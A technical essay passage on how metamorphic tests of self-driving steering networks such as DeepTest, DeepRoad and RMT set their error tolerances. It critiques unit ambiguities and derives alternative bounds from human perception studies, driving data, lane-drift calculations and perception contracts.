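Epoch's band becomes 5.6 degrees and Rambo's 2.8, assuming that only the table's label is wrong. If the program treated 0.06 as a mean squared error in the formula, the band was 13.7 degrees on this scale. The published figures do not show which of these happened.

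The 25-degree scale is also doubtful. The car's software reports the steering-wheel angle in radians, but Du and colleagues describe the same dataset's labels as one divided by the turning radius. They take this convention from NVIDIA's DAVE-2. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which tests Autumn and Chauffeur, uses the 25-degree scale and attributes it to the earlier researchers' interpretation of the data.

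Another detail in that study suggests that the scale is wrong. The study treats labels above 3 degrees as real bends and smaller ones as the natural fluctuations of a human driver, even on a straight road. But a car with its tyres held at 3 degrees drives in a circle with a radius of about 54 metres. At 20 m/s, this requires a sideways acceleration of 0.75 g, which is closer to an emergency swerve than to a fluctuation. If the labels are radians at the steering wheel, the same value is 6.9 degrees there and less than half a degree at the tyres. The radius is then about 350 metres and the acceleration 0.12 g, which is much more believable.

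So there are four candidates for Chauffeur's band at λ = 5, all expressed here in degrees at the tyres with the Lincoln's steering ratio of 14.8:

| Error used in the rule | If 1 means 25° at the tyres | If 1 means one radian at the steering wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 as a mean squared error | 13.7° | 2.1° |
| 0.06 as a root-mean-square error | 3.4° | 0.5° |

The widest band is about 26 times the narrowest. The choice of unit does not affect which images fail, as long as the program used a true mean squared error, because multiplying every angle by the same constant multiplies both sides of the rule equally. This is an advantage of DeepTest's design, but it does not show how serious a violation is. Tian and colleagues write that many of the faults could lead to fatal crashes. To check that, a reader needs to know whether a fault starts at 14 degrees or half a degree.

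### Looser for the worse model

Because the band grows with the model's own error, the least accurate model gets the easiest test. Epoch's listed error is twice Rambo's, and its band is either 1.4 times or twice as wide, depending on what the listed figures measure. Epoch also produced the fewest reports, 393 compared with Rambo's 4,854. Comparing the models by these counts means comparing results from different tests.

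If the listed errors are mean squares, the published fog counts allow a partial correction for the models' different band widths. Rambo at λ = 10 then has the same 17.7-degree band as Epoch at λ = 5. All three models together had 2,801 fog violations at λ = 10. Chauffeur and Epoch had 336 between them at λ = 5 and cannot have had more in a wider band, so at least 2,465 were Rambo's. Epoch had 135 with the same tolerance, so Rambo's narrower band does not fully explain its weakness in fog. If the listed errors are root mean squares, matching the bands would require λ = 20 for Rambo, which is outside the published range.

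The extreme case is a model that always predicts zero. Based on Du's figures, its root-mean-square error would be around 0.2, more than three times Chauffeur's, and its band would be proportionally wider. It would fail on some sharp bends, exactly the same ones as in clear weather.

DeepTest's rule also requires a human driver's angle for every image, so a tester cannot use it on unlabelled video. Scaling the band to the model's error is reasonable for testing whether fog makes a particular model worse than usual. But to decide whether a model is safe, or safer than another, a tester needs to use the same band for every model.

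### DeepRoad's fixed bound

Zhang and colleagues did use the same band for every model. They compare the model's two predictions with each other and count a violation when

$$|f(x) - f(T_{\text{in}}(x))| > \varepsilon,$$

with ε set to 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees. No human angle is involved. The images came from two Udacity test drives, with 15,212 and 5,614 frames, to which a generative network added snow or rain.

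| Weather and model | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

The models rank in the same order at every bound, with Autumn the least consistent and Rwightman the most. Other conclusions depend on the bound. At 10 degrees, Rwightman has more violations in rain (656) than in snow (334), but from 20 degrees upwards it has more in snow.

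All 5,279 of Autumn's violations in rain exceeded 40 degrees, and none fell between 10 and 40. This is odd because if rain had only made the model less accurate, some errors should have been moderate. The model's output may have jumped to an extreme value, or something may have gone wrong in the experiment.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it uses no information from earlier frames. That can't be right, because its input is optical flow, which requires at least two frames. Oinar and Kim also describe it as averaging the flow over several frames. Another explanation is that the generative network redraws each frame separately. If the snow or rain texture shifts between frames, Autumn may process the flicker as motion. The generated video would then be partly responsible for the violations. Testing Autumn on real video of rain would help show whether this is the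 cause.

### RMT's conversion of 10 degrees to 1.39

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether their degrees measure the angle of the steering wheel or of the tyres. The steering wheel is much more likely. If the tyres turn at most 25 degrees each way, a difference of more than 40 degrees requires a change from at least 15 degrees on one side to at least 15 on the other, and Autumn would have done this on thousands of highway frames. With the Lincoln's steering ratio, bounds of 10 to 40 degrees at the steering wheel equal only 0.7 to 2.7 degrees at the tyres.

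Deng and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted a similar standard for RMT, whose networks predict tyre angles between −25 and 25 degrees. They took DeepRoad's range to be −180 to 180 degrees at the steering wheel and scaled the bound in proportion:

$$\frac{10}{180/25} \approx 1.39 \text{ degrees}.$$

Elsewhere in the same study, they convert their training labels with a steering ratio of 14.4, on the grounds that 360 degrees at the steering wheel corresponds to 25 at the tyres. By that ratio, 10 degrees becomes

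$$\frac{10}{14.4} \approx 0.69 \text{ degrees}.$$

One conversion treats 25 degrees at the tyres as half a turn of the steering wheel and the other treats it as a full turn, so the tolerance is twice what the paper's own ratio implies. If DeepRoad's angles were in fact tyre angles, no conversion was needed and the equivalent tolerance is still 10 degrees.

The factor of two between 0.69 and 1.39 degrees matters for one of the three networks that Deng's group tested. When they removed the lane lines, VGG16 violated the same-steering rule in 51.89% of cases with no tolerance and 15.97% with a tolerance of 1.39 degrees. At 0.69 degrees, the rate would be between the two. Deng's group remarks that the results do not differ much at larger tolerances, which holds for Epoch and ResNet101, since they already had almost no violations. For VGG16, however, the next larger tolerance cut the rate from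 15.97% to 4.83%.

A tolerance of 1.39 degrees is also small compared with the networks' average steering errors of about 2.7 degrees. Since a root-mean-square error is never smaller than the average absolute error, DeepTest's rule at λ = 5 would have given these networks a band of at least 5.9 degrees around the driver's angle. Yet Epoch and ResNet101 almost always stayed within 1.39 degrees of their predictions on the original images, so their errors on the original and changed images must have been very similar. A tester needs this kind of evidence to justify a tolerance below 2a, but a network that barely responded to the image would show the same agreement.

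### What changed between DeepRoad's two versions

In the DeepRoad preprint, Zhang and colleagues justify having a tolerance by arguing that requiring an unchanged angle is "too strong to be practical", because a minor change may leave the car in what they call the safe zone. They do not say how large the safe zone is or why its edge might be at 10 degrees. The version published at a software engineering conference later in 2018 reports the same counts but drops this explanation, defining a consistent model only as one that stays within "certain error bounds".

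The published version adds a discussion of the study's weaknesses: there is no good standard for judging how realistic the images are, the generative network may lose objects such as trees or cars, the dataset is small, and the models are simple. The discussion does not list the choice of bound as a weakness.

DeepRoad also adds a second tool, which is meant to recognise images unlike those a model was trained on and hand control back to the driver. The tool extracts visual features with a standard image network and measures how far each new image is from the training images. At a suggested threshold of 2.5, it would reject all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The metamorphic test requires the model to steer in hard rain as it does in sunshine, but this tool would stop it from steering in hard rain at all.

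Weather may also explain less of the separation than it seems to. The sunny images came from Udacity's recordings and the rainy and snowy ones from YouTube, so the tool could have been detecting a different camera or a different part of the country. Zhang's group used only real photographs in this experiment, but running the generated images through the same tool would have been an easy way to check whether artificial rain resembles real rain.

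### What later tests use

The uncertainty about units also affects later research that reuses the models. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) tests Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, the winner of the Udacity challenge. It measures their mean absolute error against the human labels and, like the 2019 study, treats an error of 1 as 25 degrees. If the labels are radians at the steering wheel, an error of 1 is about 3.9 degrees at the tyres, and every conversion to degrees is more than six times too large.

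DeepRoad's main choices were to compare two predictions and to fix the bound in advance. RMT's same-steering rules and the 2025 snow tests by Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique do both. Liu and colleagues report violation rates at several thresholds, as DeepTest and DeepRoad did. This shows how much the result depends on the threshold but doesn't give a reason to prefer one.

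## Tolerances taken from human perception and driving

Testers can use data on human perception and driving to justify their choice of threshold. From experiments on human vision, they can estimate how much frost or fog to add to an image, and from recordings of human drivers, how far the steering angle may then change.

### If people can still see the car

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the principle that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the machine's. The 2020 taxonomy by Hu and colleagues used a formula to predict which changes people would notice. For the 2022 study, they recruited about 2,000 people and measured how much an image had to change before people became worse at recognising a car in it.

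They needed one scale for every kind of change. The settings in the image software would not do, because the same setting that makes objects in a dark photograph easier to see can wash out a bright one. So they score each changed image x′ against its original x, using two existing formulas. One predicts whether people can see the change at all. The other, visual information fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. It equals 1 for an image as good as the original and exceeds 1 if the change made the image clearer. The visual-change score is

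$$\Delta_v(x, x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or VIF} > 1,\\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x, x') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A frosted photograph with a VIF of 0.16, for example, scores 0.84.

For image changes up to some limit on this score, a model must preserve both correctness and predictions. It preserves correctness if it is at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals, which the tester can check only with labelled images. It preserves predictions if it keeps its original answer as often as it does when the change is tiny. This second requirement is an invariance relation and needs no labels.

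A model can preserve correctness without preserving its predictions. In a small example with three photographs and six brightened versions of them, the classifier ResNet50 was right on a third of the originals and a third of the brightened images, so it met the correctness requirement. It failed the prediction requirement because it kept its answer on all three slightly brightened images but on only five of the six brightened images overall.

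### A fifth of a second to decide

The participants, again recruited through Mechanical Turk, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers tested eight changes: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour shift. For each change, they used 1,000 pairs of original and changed photographs from ImageNet and showed every image to five people, and nobody saw the same photograph twice.

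To find the limits, they sorted the pairs by visual-change score, divided them into equal intervals and smoothed the results. A statistical test then picked out the score at which people's performance dropped significantly. These are four of the eight pairs of limits:

| Change | Limit for correctness | Limit for predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
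| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People's answers became less consistent at much smaller changes in image contrast than those that reduced their accuracy, which can happen if new mistakes roughly balance corrected ones. A tester would therefore use a very different range of contrast changes depending on whether the requirement was consistency or accuracy.

The limits also depend on the size of the experiment. If people are right 95% of the time on the originals, a test with 250 answers in an interval can detect a fall to about 93%, while one with 50 answers can detect only a fall to about 90%. A smaller experiment would therefore tend to give a wider range and a stricter test of the machine, although Hu's group found similar curves using random subsets with 60% of the images. The limits do not carry over to other kinds of image. On CIFAR-10, whose tiny pictures already look blurry, both frost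 limits fell to 0.61.

### Why all 13 classifiers failed

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. ResNet50 failed even though adding noise lowered its accuracy only from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. It failed because the tester could not be 95% sure that there was no drop. Even a model with no real drop would usually fail such a test. ResNet50 would pass if the tester allowed a drop of 1.5 points. The tester must therefore still choose a tolerance for the output, even with a limit on the input.

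Some of the failures on CIFAR-10 were much clearer. Changing the contrast lowered the accuracy of one network, RLAT, from 99.4% to 91.3%.

Hu and colleagues also argue that the prediction requirement exposes faults that accuracy misses, but their two examples are weak. One depends on differences of about a tenth of a percentage point. The other uses the results for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10, which contain an error, since RLAT's accuracy falls by 4.8 points although only 2.3% of its answers change. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of answers that change, so the figures may be in the wrong order.

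### From one limit to the whole scale

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to 14 kinds of change, 16 categories of object and 7,718 participants. They compared people with models across the whole scale of change from 0 to 1, instead of using a single limit. A model's human-relative score is 1 if it does at least as well as people at every level of change, and lower the more it falls behind.

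No model matched human accuracy across the whole scale of visual change. Under Gaussian noise, three models were at least as consistent as people at every level, and more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. One of these models was more accurate than another under noise but changed its answers more often, which supports testing consistency separately from accuracy.

ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted images, covered only 33% to 59% of this wider range for the nine changes that both included. Retraining a standard network on about 12,000 images from the full range raised its human-relative accuracy score for glass blur from 0.57 to 0.77. Shen and colleagues also found that people responded similarly within a group of four kinds of noise and within a group of five kinds of blur, so a tester can reuse the human results within each group.

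The method has several gaps when applied to driving. VIF works only for changes to pixel values, which excludes mirroring and rotation. Neither experiment included fog or rain, though the method would probably work for fog, which mainly lowers contrast. The score also covers the whole picture, and a distant pedestrian may occupy only a fiftieth of its width, so fog could hide the pedestrian completely while the score stayed below the limit.

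The method mainly sets an input range. A frost limit of 0.84 gives the tester a reason to stop adding frost, but no basis for deciding whether the steering may then move by half a degree or by five. To decide that, the tester needs to know how much steering varies among people who drive acceptably.

### The same road, 62 drivers

In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) had 62 people drive the same car around a 71.9-kilometre route in southern Germany. On straight stretches of country road, a typical driver's distance from the lane centre had a standard deviation of 24 centimetres. After allowing for how each driver took bends, the usual positions of different drivers had a standard deviation of about 11 centimetres, with extremes roughly 25 centimetres to either side of the lane centre. In bends, drivers were on average 15 centimetres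 to the right of the lane centre.

Other studies give different figures, so testers have no single human value to copy. *Typical Values for Driving Performance* (Green, Cullinane and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 36 studies and found an average standard deviation of lane position of 18 centimetres for undistracted driving on public roads. *How standard deviation of lane position is affected by driving environment* (Brown, Milavetz and colleagues, 2026) pooled simulator data from 1,719 people and found that the figure changes with the speed limit, the number of lanes, the traffic, the driver's age and the simulator.

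To see how fog changes a person's driving, Saffarian, Happee and de Winter (2012), in *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?*, put the same 27 people through clear and foggy sessions on a simulated straight motorway. The participants followed another car at 80 km/h and could see it up to about 35 metres away in the fog. When they controlled their own speed, the results were:

| | Clear | Fog |
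|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of lane position | 0.30 m | 0.26 m |
| Average speed of turning the wheel | 0.59°/s | 0.81°/s |
| Average distance to the car in front | 59 m | 26 m |

In fog, the simulator drivers put more effort into steering and kept a steadier lane position. In recordings from real American roads, however, lane position varied more when fog reduced visibility. The real-road result is probably the better guide to everyday driving, because the simulator's lanes were 5 metres wide, the participants had instructions to stay in the middle, and nobody could get hurt. Neither Haselberger's group nor Saffarian's compared dry weather with rain.

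### From human spread to a tolerance

Green and colleagues also list the variation in steering itself. In normal driving, the steering-wheel angle had an average standard deviation of 1.44 degrees. Suppose that this describes how much acceptable steering varies at one spot on the road, that the variation follows a normal distribution, and that fog does not change the right angle. The difference between two independent acceptable angles then has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.44, or 2.04 degrees. For 95% of such pairs to pass, the tolerance has to be

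$$\varepsilon = 1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.44^\circ \approx 4.0^\circ$$

at the steering wheel. With the Lincoln's steering ratio of 14.8, that is 0.27 degrees at the tyres.

If people's steering varies more in fog, the tolerance should be wider. Saffarian's drivers turned the wheel 37% faster in fog. If the spread of their steering angles grew in the same proportion, which is only a guess, it would reach 1.98 degrees and ε would rise to

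$$1.96 \times \sqrt{1.44^2 + 1.98^2} \approx 4.8^\circ,$$

or 0.32 degrees at the tyres.

The rule ε ≥ d + 2a gives a stricter guarantee against false alarms. If a is set to cover 95% of a driver's angles in clear weather, it is 2.8 degrees. With d at zero, the smallest tolerance the rule allows is then 5.6 degrees at the steering wheel, or 0.38 degrees at the tyres.

All three results are narrower than the tolerances in the published tests. If DeepRoad's smallest bound, 10 degrees, refers to the steering wheel, it is about two and a half times the 4.0-degree tolerance. RMT's tolerance of 1.39 degrees at the tyres is about five times the 0.27-degree tolerance.

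The weakest assumption is that 1.44 degrees describes one spot on the road. It is an average of only five values, each measuring variation along a whole stretch. Part of that variation comes from bends in the road, which would make ε too large. A better experiment would place many drivers at the same point in a simulator, with and without fog, and record what each did next. Failing that, recordings of everyday driving could supply figures for particular kinds of road. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (2025) uses such recordings, made at six places in the United States, which include estimates of lane position.

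Differences between drivers matter less when a tester compares two outputs of the same model than when the tester compares the model's output with a human's recorded steering angle. On a straight road, a driver who keeps the car 20 centimetres right of the lane centre holds the wheel as straight as one who keeps it in the middle. But the model may have learned a different lane position from the recorded driver's. It will then steer towards the position it learned, and the tolerance for a comparison with the human's angle has to allow for that.

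### Are people a good standard?

People may drive badly in fog. Saffarian's group cites British motorway measurements in which about 30% of vehicles followed within two seconds of the one ahead when visibility was 150 metres, about two and a half times the share in clear weather. The group's own participants mostly drove at 80 km/h when they could see only about 35 metres. A car at that speed needs 58 metres to stop on a dry road, given the one-second delay assumed earlier. One participant slowed to about 40 km/h so that he could stop for an obstacle, and the researchers excluded his session because he had fallen too far behind the car in front.

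Saffarian and colleagues partly defend drivers who follow closely in fog. People felt more at risk and made more steering corrections when the car ahead disappeared, so staying close let them use it as a guide. The researchers recommend slowing down rather than dropping back. Some drivers slow down without meaning to. In the simulator experiment of *Foggy perception slows us down*, ten people trying to drive at set speeds averaged 67.9 km/h in clear conditions and 53.1 km/h in fog.

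These failings matter less for a steering tolerance than for a required speed or following distance. They also don't affect Hu's method much, because it uses people only to decide how far the test should go. If people can no longer recognise a car in thick frost, the test no longer requires the machine to recognise it.

Cars also have sensors that people lack, such as radar, and Shen's results show that some networks can outperform people on very noisy images. The human limit is therefore best treated as a minimum, which the tester can raise for a better-equipped car. Lowering it because a car's sensors are worse than human eyes would be harder to justify. *Rained Out*, by the American motoring organisation AAA, reports that cars with lane-keeping systems left their lane 69% of the time when tested in simulated rain in 2021. A human driver who did that would be unfit to drive, though newer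 systems may do better.

A more serious difficulty is that the limits come from people recognising cars in photographs, which is a different task from driving. Someone may correctly answer "car" after a fifth of a second without being able to judge how far away the car is or where the lane goes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the limits apply only to the task and the kind of image they tested. To get a fog limit for steering, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people steering through altered video and find the fog density at which their steering changed. Asking people to rate a model's predictions, as Deng's group did for RMT, is easier, but those raters often disagreed.

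Average driving is also not necessarily safe. In Green's review, the steering-wheel angle had a standard deviation of 1.44 degrees in normal driving and 1.51 degrees when drivers were distracted. The figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but a tolerance based on either would hardly separate attentive drivers from distracted ones. Basing the tolerance only on careful drivers would help.

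It would still not account for the fact that people correct their errors. At 20 m/s, a car with a 2.85-metre wheelbase whose tyres are 0.27 degrees off drifts about 33 centimetres in the first second, already more than the usual human variation in lane position. A person would normally notice and steer back, whereas a model could repeat the same error on every frame and still pass the test. Whether the drift is dangerous depends on how much room the car has, which the spread of human steering does not measure.

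## Tolerances taken from vehicle safety limits

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side. From that distance, a tester can work out how large a steering error the car can tolerate and for how long.

### From lane width to a steering error

Suppose the car is driving along a straight road at speed v, and its tyres point e radians away from the correct angle. If the wheelbase is L, the error turns the car at a rate of ve/L, so after a time t the car points vet/L away from the direction of the road. Its sideways speed is v times that angle and grows steadily from zero. The car therefore moves sideways by

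$$y = \frac{v^2 e\, t^2}{2L}.$$

At 20 m/s with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, a steering error of 1 degree at the tyres moves the car 1.25 metres sideways in one second. Staying within the 0.9 metres available limits the error to 0.72 degrees at the tyres, or 10.7 degrees at the Lincoln's steering wheel. DeepRoad's smallest bound, 10 degrees, is close to this limit if it refers to the steering wheel, though the match is probably a coincidence. DeepTest's band for Chauffeur could be narrower than the limit or far wider, depending on which reading of its units is right.

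The limit falls with the square of both speed and duration:

| Speed | Error lasts 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 11.6° | 2.9° | 0.72° |
| 20 m/s | 2.9° | 0.72° | 0.18° |
| 30 m/s | 1.3° | 0.32° | 0.08° |

A single tolerance for city streets and motorways will therefore be too strict for one or too loose for the other. The limit also depends on lane width. A lane 3 metres wide leaves only 0.6 metres on each side of the car, which lowers the one-second limit at 20 m/s to 0.48 degrees.

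### When only one frame is wrong

In the Udacity recordings, an error on one frame lasts 0.05 seconds. At 20 m/s, a 5-degree error on a single frame moves the car less than 2 centimetres sideways, compared with about 6 metres if the error lasts a second. A real car would probably move even less, because its steering wheel would have to turn 74 degrees in those 0.05 seconds.

However, at the end of that frame the car is pointing 1.8 degrees away from the direction of the road. If the model steers back by 1 degree, the car is straight again after five more frames and ends up about 9 centimetres off its line. If the model returns to the steering angle for a straight road, the car keeps drifting and crosses the lane marking about 1.4 seconds later.

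A tester can therefore allow a larger error on one frame only if the model corrects its effect. Recorded video cannot show whether the model does so, because the video follows the human driver's path.

### What the 0.72 degrees assumes

The same problem affects the one-second limit. A car that has used up its 0.9 metres after one second points 5 degrees towards the edge of the road and is moving sideways at 1.8 m/s, so it will leave the lane whatever the model does next. The table shows how this and other assumptions change the limit at 20 m/s.

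| Change to the calculation | Largest error for one second |
|---|---|
| None | 0.72° |
| The front axle must stay in the lane as well as the rear | 0.56° |
| The car starts 25 cm nearer the lane marking | 0.52° |
| The car must straighten up inside the lane, steering back by 1° | 0.49° |
| The car understeers by 2° per g | 1.09° |

The last row is higher because an understeering car turns less for the same steering angle. A tester can replace this assumed steering response with a measurement from the actual car. The time the model takes to detect and correct an error is harder to establish, and the limit is very sensitive to it.

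*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, by Haq and colleagues, derives a tolerance in a similar way. It gives 2.5 degrees as the steering error that takes a car 1 metre from the lane centre at 30 km/h in 2.7 seconds, a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time. A car travelling in a straight line at 2.5 degrees to the lane would drift about 1 metre, since it covers 22.5 metres in that time. But a car with its tyres turned by 2.5 degrees follows a curve, and by the formula above it would drift almost 4 metres. The limit for a 1-metre drift is about 0.6 degrees.

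### From a safe error to a tolerance

The lane limits how far the output on the changed image may be from the right angle, whereas ε limits how far it may be from the output on the original image. As the earlier inequality showed, a model whose original output is within a of the right angle can pass with an error of up to a + d + ε. To keep that error below the lane limit $e_{\max}$, the tester needs

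$$\varepsilon \le e_{\max} - a - d.$$

To avoid false alarms, ε must be at least d + 2a. In the human steering data, a was about 0.19 degrees at the tyres. With d at zero and $e_{\max}$ at 0.72 degrees, any tolerance from 0.38 to 0.53 degrees meets both conditions. RMT's 1.39 degrees is too wide for this car and speed, because a model that passes the test could be 1.58 degrees off and drift almost 2 metres in a second.

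No tolerance meets both conditions at speeds above about 81 km/h. If the car must also straighten up inside its lane, as in the 0.49-degree row, no tolerance meets them even at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The tester then has to accept some false alarms or missed faults, or show that the model corrects its errors in less than a second.

### How much error a controller can absorb

The drift formula assumes that nothing corrects the error while it lasts. In many driving systems, a perception component estimates the car's position and direction, and a separate controller calculates the steering angle from them. A tester who knows the controller's formula can use the same lane margin to derive a limit on perception errors that holds however long the errors last.

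Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, study a standard rule called the Stanley controller. Let y be the distance of the front axle from the lane centre and θ the car's angle to the lane, both positive to the right. For small angles, the rule sets the steering angle to

$$\delta = -\hat{\theta} - \frac{K\hat{y}}{v},$$

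where the hats mark estimates and K sets how firmly the car returns to the centre. The front axle moves sideways at a speed of v(θ + δ). If the estimates are exact, this equals −Ky, so the car always moves back towards the centre.

Now let the estimated position be wrong by up to Δ metres and the estimated angle by up to β radians. These errors can push the car outwards at no more than KΔ + vβ. When the car reaches the edge of its margin, m metres from the centre, the controller pulls it back at Km. The car therefore stays within the margin if

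$$\Delta + \frac{v\beta}{K} \le m.$$

If m is 0.9 metres, K is 1 per second and v is 20 m/s, perception can misjudge the position by 0.2 metres and the angle by 2 degrees without exceeding m, because the angle error adds 0.70 metres to the 0.2. At 30 m/s, the same two errors add up to 1.25 metres, which exceeds m. They are also too large at 20 m/s for a gentler controller with K at 0.5, so a network that is accurate enough for one controller may be unsafe with another.

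For a metamorphic test, suppose the estimates on the clear image are within 0.1 metres and 0.5 degrees of the truth. At 20 m/s, errors of that size use up 0.27 metres of the 0.9-metre limit. Fog could then shift the position by a further 0.2 metres and the angle by a further 1.2 degrees before the total reached the limit. The Udacity networks have no separate controller to analyse, so the tester has to fall back on the drift formula or have the model drive in a simulator.

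### Perception contracts

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, generalise this reasoning. They start from a safety envelope, the set of vehicle states from which harm can still be avoided, such as positions within the lane. More exactly, they need a set R of safe states that the controller never leaves when its information is perfect. A perception contract M lists, for every true state x, the estimates that the controller can receive without leaving R. In the notation of Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, the two requirements are

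$$h(x, c) \in M(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x, g(z)) \in R \ \text{ for every } z \in M(x).$$

Here h(x, c) is what the perception component outputs in state x under conditions c (such as fog), g is the controller, and f gives the car's next state. Both requirements must hold for every x in R and every condition considered. If they do, and f describes the real car, a car that starts in R stays there.

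Engineers can prove the second requirement mathematically because it involves only the controller and the car. They can only test the first, since nobody can describe every picture a camera might take. A metamorphic test can help by supplying foggy versions of scenes whose true states are known.

Astorga's group applied the method to a simulated electric vehicle that uses a neural network, LaneNet, to find its lane. They divided the car's possible positions and angles into 40 regions and collected 24,144 pairs of true and estimated values. For each region, a learning program generated a contract, and a solver searched for an estimate that satisfied the contract but would break the safety rule. The program revised the contract until the solver found no such estimate.

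Their first rule required the car to get closer to the lane centre, or better aligned with it, at every step. All the training images were safe in only 22 of the 40 regions. Near the centre, even a tiny misjudgement can make the car appear to be on the wrong side of the line, so it steers away. This breaks the rule but is harmless. When they dropped the requirement for cars already near the centre, the number of safe regions rose to 30, and the program found a contract for every one. In these regions, the contracts correctly classified 99.91% of new estimates from simulated drives.

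These results are for a car travelling at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) on simulated roads by day and at dawn, so they don't supply a tolerance for fog on a motorway. A slow test can also mislead. In one example, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the car misidentified which lane it was in and did not steer back towards its own. The error did not break the safety rule at low speed but would have done at a higher one.

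Miao and colleagues tried a related method in bad weather. Their system takes the perception component's estimate, works out which true states could have produced it, and controls the car as if the most dangerous of them were real. They tested it on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. It kept the car safe in 33 of them and lengthened journeys by only 2.8% on average. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to contracts that did not cover the errors perception made.

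The method can also help set an input range. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses contracts to find the range of environmental conditions, such as lighting, in which a vision-based automated aircraft landing system remains stable. A similar calculation for a car could give the densest fog in which the test should still require normal lane-keeping.

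### Barrier functions and safe distances

A contract takes the controller as given and asks how much error it can absorb. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, instead design the controller to allow for error. A control barrier function measures how far a system is from the edge of its safety envelope and limits how fast it may approach that edge. If b is a car's distance from the lane marking, one such rule is

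$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha b.$$

With α at 1 per second, a car 0.4 metres from the marking may approach it at no more than 0.4 m/s. If its position estimate could be wrong by 0.2 metres, a robust controller must assume only 0.2 metres remain and halve that speed. Dean's group builds this kind of margin into the rule and uses it to calculate how much error a learned perception component may make. They tested the idea on a simulated Segway. A more cautious controller permits a wider tolerance but also restricts how the car can drive.

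*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) treats perception errors as random and gives a condition under which the car remains mean-square stable. This guarantee is weaker because a car that is stable on average can still occasionally leave its lane.

For the distance to the car in front, a tester can use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the company Mobileye published in 2017. Its minimum gap assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates during its reaction time ρ and then brakes more gently:

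$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

The subscripts r and f stand for the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's acceleration, and $b_r$ and $b_f$ are the two braking rates. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is one second, a is 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 56.5 metres. A car following at 65 metres can therefore overestimate the gap by up to 8.5 metres without being too close. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed braking rates, which are lower on a wet road.

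### Does an error on recorded images predict a crash?

A limit in degrees is useful only if models that exceed it on recorded images also drive worse. To compare image tests with driving tests, Haq and colleagues ran Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda in 90 simulated scenarios that included rain, snow and fog. For each scenario, they measured the model's average steering error on images from a correctly driven route, then let the model steer. A model failed the image test if its average error reached 2.5 degrees, and the driving test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the lane centre.

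| Model | Scenarios that failed on images: also failed when driving | Scenarios that passed on images: failed when driving |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 36 of 37 | 40 of 53 |
| Chauffeur | 15 of 15 | 57 of 75 |
| Komanda | 23 of 24 | 53 of 66 |

Overall, the models failed the driving test in 97% of the scenarios they had failed on images and in 77% of those they had passed. Failing on images was therefore a fairly reliable warning of a driving failure, though passing gave very little reassurance. An earlier study by the same group, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, tested two of these models in 50 scenarios. The image and driving tests disagreed in 44% of cases for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and in every disagreement the model passed the image test but failed the driving test.

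The 2.5-degree limit probably explains some of the passes, since the drift formula gives about 0.6 degrees for the same conditions. The rank correlation between steering error and distance from the lane centre does not depend on any limit, and it was below 0.5 for all three models, so the limit can't explain all of the mismatch. If the researchers' 25-degree scale is wrong, the simulated car may also have turned its tyres too far, which would help explain why it failed so often.

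In one scenario, the model's error was below 1 degree on every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. This is consistent with the drift formula, under which a 1-degree error held in one direction at 30 km/h would move the car 1.5 metres in 2.6 seconds.

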